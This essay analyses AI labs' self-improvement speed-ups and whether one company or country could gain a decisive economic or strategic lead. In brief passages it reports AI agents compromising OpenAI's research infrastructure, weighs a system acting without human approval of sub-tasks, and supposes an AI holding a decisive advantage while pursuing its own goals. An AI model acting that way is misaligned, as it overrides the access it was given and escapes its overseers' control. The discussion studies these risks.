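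Six weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the company's faster progress to advances in self-improvement (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). He may have meant newer models than those the report covered, or may simply have been promoting them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, reports 3.1 working days of agent effort for every human working day. By October the typical researcher was running 5.7 agent working days each day, eleven times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). The effect on the models looks much smaller. Using its own version of Epoch AI's index, OpenAI puts progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's 14, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно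 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Most of that period came before the surge in agent use, so the trend may not yet reflect it.

| Laboratory | What the measurement compares | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2026 with a year earlier (METR) | 2 times, range 1.3 to 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Internal index after and before April 2026 | 1.3 times, could be chance |
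| OpenAI | Its trend since August 2025 with Epoch AI's since late 2024 | 1.2 times |

These numbers conflict less than the headlines about them do. DeepMind's 1.3 is at the bottom of METR's range, and DeepMind had too few months of data to tell a real 30% gain from noise. Epoch AI's trend also overlaps with OpenAI's, which brings the ratio between them closer to 1.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its staff, agents would multiply it by 1.7 (1/0.6). If output were proportional to computing power, the multiple would be 1.4 (1/0.7). Output almost certainly rises less than proportionally, so the true multiples are lower. They also describe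 a team's work, not the company's progress.

### What still slows the loop

Agents do much worse on real research than on tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best public models succeed half the time on test tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. Inside OpenAI, agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The length at which they succeed half the time is therefore nearer to three hours than 27. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is widening. Test designers need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and much real work can't be marked that way. The comparison isn't exact, since researchers choose what to delegate and may hand over harder tasks as agents improve.

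People also still supply most of the important ideas. Researchers credited colleagues with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some pretraining staff said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments, because the tasks that machines do badly take up more of the remaining time. Computing power may become the tighter limit. Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the strongest version of this worry, since research sped up about twofold without running short of chips. He still thinks a shortage could slow research later, particularly if the best algorithms outperform others only in very large training runs. He calls a runaway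 loop "far from inevitable", but expects AI to take over its own research much sooner than he previously did.

So far the speed-up has not put one company far ahead of the rest. If Anthropic alone had worked at double speed for a year, it would have gained an extra year of progress, or about 14 points on Epoch AI's index. Its public lead in November was five points and lasted about a week. Its rivals must have had much of the same speed-up, or Anthropic must be holding back much more than they are.

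### What a head start is worth

The value of a lead in time depends on how fast the economies are growing. If a follower is always one year behind and both economies grow by 3% a year, the leader is 3% larger. If both double every month and the follower is six months behind, the leader is 2^6, or 64, times as large.

| Follower's lag | 3% growth a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months | Doubling every month |
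|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.002 | 1.06 | 1.26 | 2 |
| Six months | 1.015 | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |
| One year | 1.03 | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

A small project must outgrow the rest of the world by an enormous factor to match its combined output. A company that produces 0.1% of world output must grow about a thousandfold relative to everyone else, which takes ten doublings. Anthropic, with revenue of about $65 billion a year, would need almost eleven. A country with a quarter of world output needs to grow only threefold relative to the others, or 1.6 doublings. If output doubled every month, the company would need a lead of ten months and the country a lead of seven weeks. At today's growth rates, both would need a longer lead than any in the history of technology.

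In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expects that if past trends continue, the world economy will go through a transition of roughly a decade and then perhaps double every few months or faster. But he doubts that anyone would hold a lead of many months by then. He points out that single innovations have typically been tiny compared with the world economy.

The ratio can grow without limit even when the lag doesn't change. Forethought uses a curve on which the growth rate rises in proportion to output:

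Y(*t*) = Y0 / (1 − *k*Y0*t*)

Y0 is output at the start and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The formula gives infinite output at the date T = 1/(*k*Y0), so it can also be written as Y(*t*) = 1/(*k*(T − *t*)). A follower on the same curve, but later by a lag L, produces 1/(*k*(T + L − *t*)). Dividing one by the other gives

leader / follower = 1 + L/(T − *t*)

If the follower stays exactly one year behind, the leader is 10% larger ten years before T, twice as large one year before, 13 times as large one month before and 53 times as large one week before. No real economy would reach T, because limits on energy, materials or the speed at which machines can build machines would slow its growth first, and the follower would then close the gap. Forethought suggests that a leader could prevent this by using its temporary advantage to claim the energy of the solar system, since less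 than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth. It is unsure whether a country with 60% of output could claim much more than 60% of space.

Bostrom's case for a decisive strategic advantage has the same structure. He thought the gap between the leading project and the next would typically be a few months to a few years. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would be over before the next project began its own, while one lasting decades would give many projects time to begin theirs.

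### Copying, secrecy and theft

A follower that relies on copying lags by the time copying takes, so the results above are very sensitive to leaks. If output doubles every month, cutting the lag from six months to three reduces the leader's advantage from 64-fold to eightfold, and cutting it to one month reduces the advantage to twofold. A thief who obtains a trained model's parameters has the whole model at once, whereas a nineteenth-century mechanic who copied machines had to rebuild them from memory. But a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only a tenth as many copies of the model, and so is still 3.3 doublings behind.

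A country would have great trouble closing the leaks. Besides the customers who learn from a model's answers, Forethought lists spies, hackers and buyers who take robots and chips apart. Sales abroad also raise a country's income while lowering its share of future output, so the government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable deals. In Forethought's example, American AI systems tell workers in existing German factories how to build robots. Those robots are then in Germany, as is the next generation they build. A single company has an advantage over a country here because it can decide not to sell.

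Leaks may already be slowing. DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis said that commercial pressure now leads companies to withhold research they would once have published (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Memory chips were also scarce at the time. Such a shortage limits the leader as well as its followers, but it favours whoever has already bought the chips.

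### Selling work instead of tools

Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2% of the gains from new technology. A maker of general AI could differ from those innovators because it would be selling labour, and so could charge for part of the wage bill, whereas a company that sells a better loom can charge for part of the saving on cloth. Suppose wages are 60% of national income and AI could do half of that work at almost no cost. The saving would be 30% of national income. If AI companies at first kept 7% of the saving, which is Nordhaus's central value for the appropriability ratio *a*, they would take about 2% of national income. If they kept 90%, they would take 27%.

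Selling labour therefore makes the saving much larger, but who gets it still depends on competition. In Forethought's example of the German factories, a lone American AI company might charge monopoly prices and take most of the gain, while several competing ones might leave most of it to the factories' owners. The most a company could charge would also fall over time, because no one will pay more for a machine than for a person who could do the same job, and people who have lost their jobs to machines will accept lower pay.

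*AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law review article, disputes the assumption that one firm must end up with the whole market. In a natural monopoly, such as a water network, one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than two could. The article describes the AI industry as highly innovative despite having few companies, and warns that action against their market power could raise prices and lower quality in the long run by reducing the reward for innovation.

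Secret use avoids the price problem. A company that uses an advance only in its own work keeps the whole saving, so *a* is 100%, but the saving covers only what the company itself does. Hanson's UberTool therefore had to enter one industry after another. An AI laboratory can more easily use the advance in its own research. METR examined three Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen, so companies already sell one model while working with a better one. Complete secrecy would cost far more, because a laboratory that sold nothing would have to persuade investors to replace tens of billions of dollars a year in revenue.

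### Weak links

Artificial intelligence that could do any mental task would cover far more of the economy than steam or railways did. Economists doubt that output would rise in proportion, because jobs across the economy depend on one another, like the stages of drug research.

Two quantities decide how much this matters: the fraction *f* of tasks that machines do at almost no cost, and the elasticity of substitution ε, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At ε = 0 it cannot do so at all. If every worker moves to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

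(1/(1 − *f*))^(1/(1−ε))

| Tasks automated | Rise in output at ε = 0 | Rise in output at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Perfect machines that could do half of all tasks would at most quadruple output at these elasticities. The explosive gains come from automating the last tenth of tasks. The formula also overstates the gains, since it assumes that people can retrain at once and that there is enough equipment for everyone.

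Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold output back weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they fitted a model with weak links to the record of American automation and let machines take over research as well as production. Growth speeds up slowly in the model, with output only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. Fitting the model to the historical record grounds this result in evidence, but it also carries forward a pace of automation that AI may already be exceeding.

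Weak links also shift spending toward whoever supplies what is still scarce. Suppose machines do half of all tasks, people spend half their income on those tasks, and ε is 0.5. If the price of machine work then falls a hundredfold relative to everything else, its share of spending drops from 50% to about 9%. Farming's share fell in the same way when food became cheap. A company with no competitors could keep its price up, though the economy would then gain much less, or it could buy the scarce things itself. Forethought's imaginary company has to buy them, so its difficulty lies in acquiring factories and machines.

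### One system or many services

Hanson has a separate reason to doubt that the breadth of AI would put one project in charge of everything. His Overcoming Bias post *How Lumpy AI Services?* distinguishes lumps in innovation from lumps in tasks. It discusses a report by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, who expected advanced AI to consist of many narrow services from separate suppliers. Learning a new task would itself be one of these services.

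Hanson compares the single all-purpose AI to the giant monopoly that Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce. Companies make some things themselves when the work needs close coordination with their main decisions, or when they can't write a workable contract with a supplier. Otherwise buying tends to be cheaper, and smaller firms tend to be more efficient. An AI that did everything would need a reason to be that large. He complains that people worried about AI treat it as "a glorious new shiny unified thing" and assume that the history of firms and software doesn't apply to it.

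Among Drexler's critics, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that systems trained as a whole had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from parts, first in vision and then in language. Richard Ngo expected services that need similar abilities to merge. Peter McCluskey, who was only mildly persuaded by Drexler, considered a search for a cancer cure. If people had to approve each sub-task, the cure might arrive hours or months later than it would from a single system acting freely. He found the example unsettling because it was close to a real temptation.

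Events since then favour Shah and Ngo on how many tasks one system can do. One general model now writes code, translates and answers scientific questions, and developers build specialised products on top of it. Events favour Hanson on the number of suppliers, since several companies sell such models and none has kept a clear lead. AI might nevertheless remove one limit on the size of firms. No manager can take in everything that the staff of even a medium-sized business know, which is a reason to leave decisions to many separate people and companies. A machine that could take it all in would weaken that reason, and would make the long record of large firms that stopped growing a less reliable guide to the future.

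### Why a country has better odds than a company

Forethought considers a country much more likely than a company to outgrow everyone else, because a country starts much closer to half of world output. It says that Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar gain would take the United States from about a quarter to about 70%. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because on Maddison's figures Britain's share less than doubled between 1820 and 1870, when it reached 9.1%. An eightfold rise to that level would have to start from about 1.1%, long before steam power mattered.

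No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips in particular pass through many countries. Forethought answers that a country producing more than half of world output could withstand cutting itself off from trade. If a sudden end to trade reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, that country would still produce more than half of what was left, and its rapid growth would soon make up the loss. It might not have to stop trading, since being able to do so would get it better terms. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so they could try this without first increasing their share.

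Members of such a coalition might fear that some of them would later turn on the rest. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25, and 14 of the 26 could do it again after that. Members who foresee this might prefer that no coalition form. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology or a single government could hold such a group together.

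### Choosing the comparison class

Much of the dispute is about which past events are similar to machine intelligence. Forecasters can compare it to an invention, a firm, a nation or a species, and these comparisons give very different base rates.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI could belong to one of two classes. In the first, AI is a technology like others, and the chance that a single project takes over is 0.1%. In the second, it is the arrival of a new and better kind of mind, like early humans among the Neanderthals, and the chance is 20%. A forecaster who gives the second class a weight of 4% gets an overall chance of 0.9%, and one who gives it 50% gets 10%. These are roughly the odds that Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed over in 2008, so two people could agree on the whole historical record and still be that far apart. Both totals depend mostly on the weight given to the second class,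 and statistics can't supply that weight because the class has only one past member.

Checking whether the cause of each historical regularity still applies to AI gives more guidance than choosing one reference class for everything. Competition among sellers limits how much profit an innovator keeps, whether or not the product is intelligent, so the record on profits should carry over as long as there are several sellers. The record on copying needs adjusting because a trained model is a file, while most past technologies were machines, skills or materials. Software is a closer comparison and suggests shorter leads, although few followers can afford the chips. The steady supply of human researchers behind the past century's smooth growth is the assumption most likely to fail, because AI changes that supply directly and no earlier invention did.

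Hanson's own record is a reason to be cautious about relying on long trends. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that progress was unlikely to be lumpy enough for it to arrive without much warning. In 2026, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the firm Gladstone AI that they expected full self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months. Hanson may have been badly wrong about the date, but he could still be right that the gains will be shared, and he would predict similar answers from several laboratories.

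### Whether law and force would come first

Antitrust law has worked far too slowly to stop a takeover completed within months. The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil about thirty years after the company came to dominate American refining. Governments can move much faster when they think national security is at stake. President Wilson took over the American railways in December 1917, eight months after the country entered the First World War. Courts can also block such actions quickly. President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later.

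Forethought expects a company on its way to dominance to use the courts in this way, to lobby hard, and to make the government depend on its services so that any interruption would hurt. The government would have a strong motive to act, because factories that double every month could soon be making weapons. The company would have to build those factories in the open, so officials could see it heading towards economic dominance well before this showed up in sales figures. Earlier steps are harder to see, because a laboratory can develop a much better model without telling anyone. OpenAI has itself argued that the law should require companies to track and publish signs of self-improvement.

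Pressure for rules has grown inside the industry. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). That month the American congressman Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI (*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*).

OpenAI's experience that summer illustrates how hard it is to make a partial restriction effective. After discovering in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it allowed work on its Astra model only in more secure facilities. The computing power it gave to Astra-class training fell by a further 59% the following week, but its researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A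 law that restricted only the most dangerous model might likewise shift chips to other models.

Foreign governments might act before domestic courts did. A rival that stays a fixed time behind the leader can calculate that its position will be far worse in six months than it is today, which gives it a reason to sabotage or attack early. Data centres are large, few and easy to find. Forethought deliberately leaves sabotage and attack by rivals out of its analysis. The American nuclear monopoly is some evidence that leaders and rivals both hold back, but Bostrom questioned how far that evidence applies to AI. An AI system that held a similar advantage and pursued its own goals might have none of the Americans' reasons to hold back.
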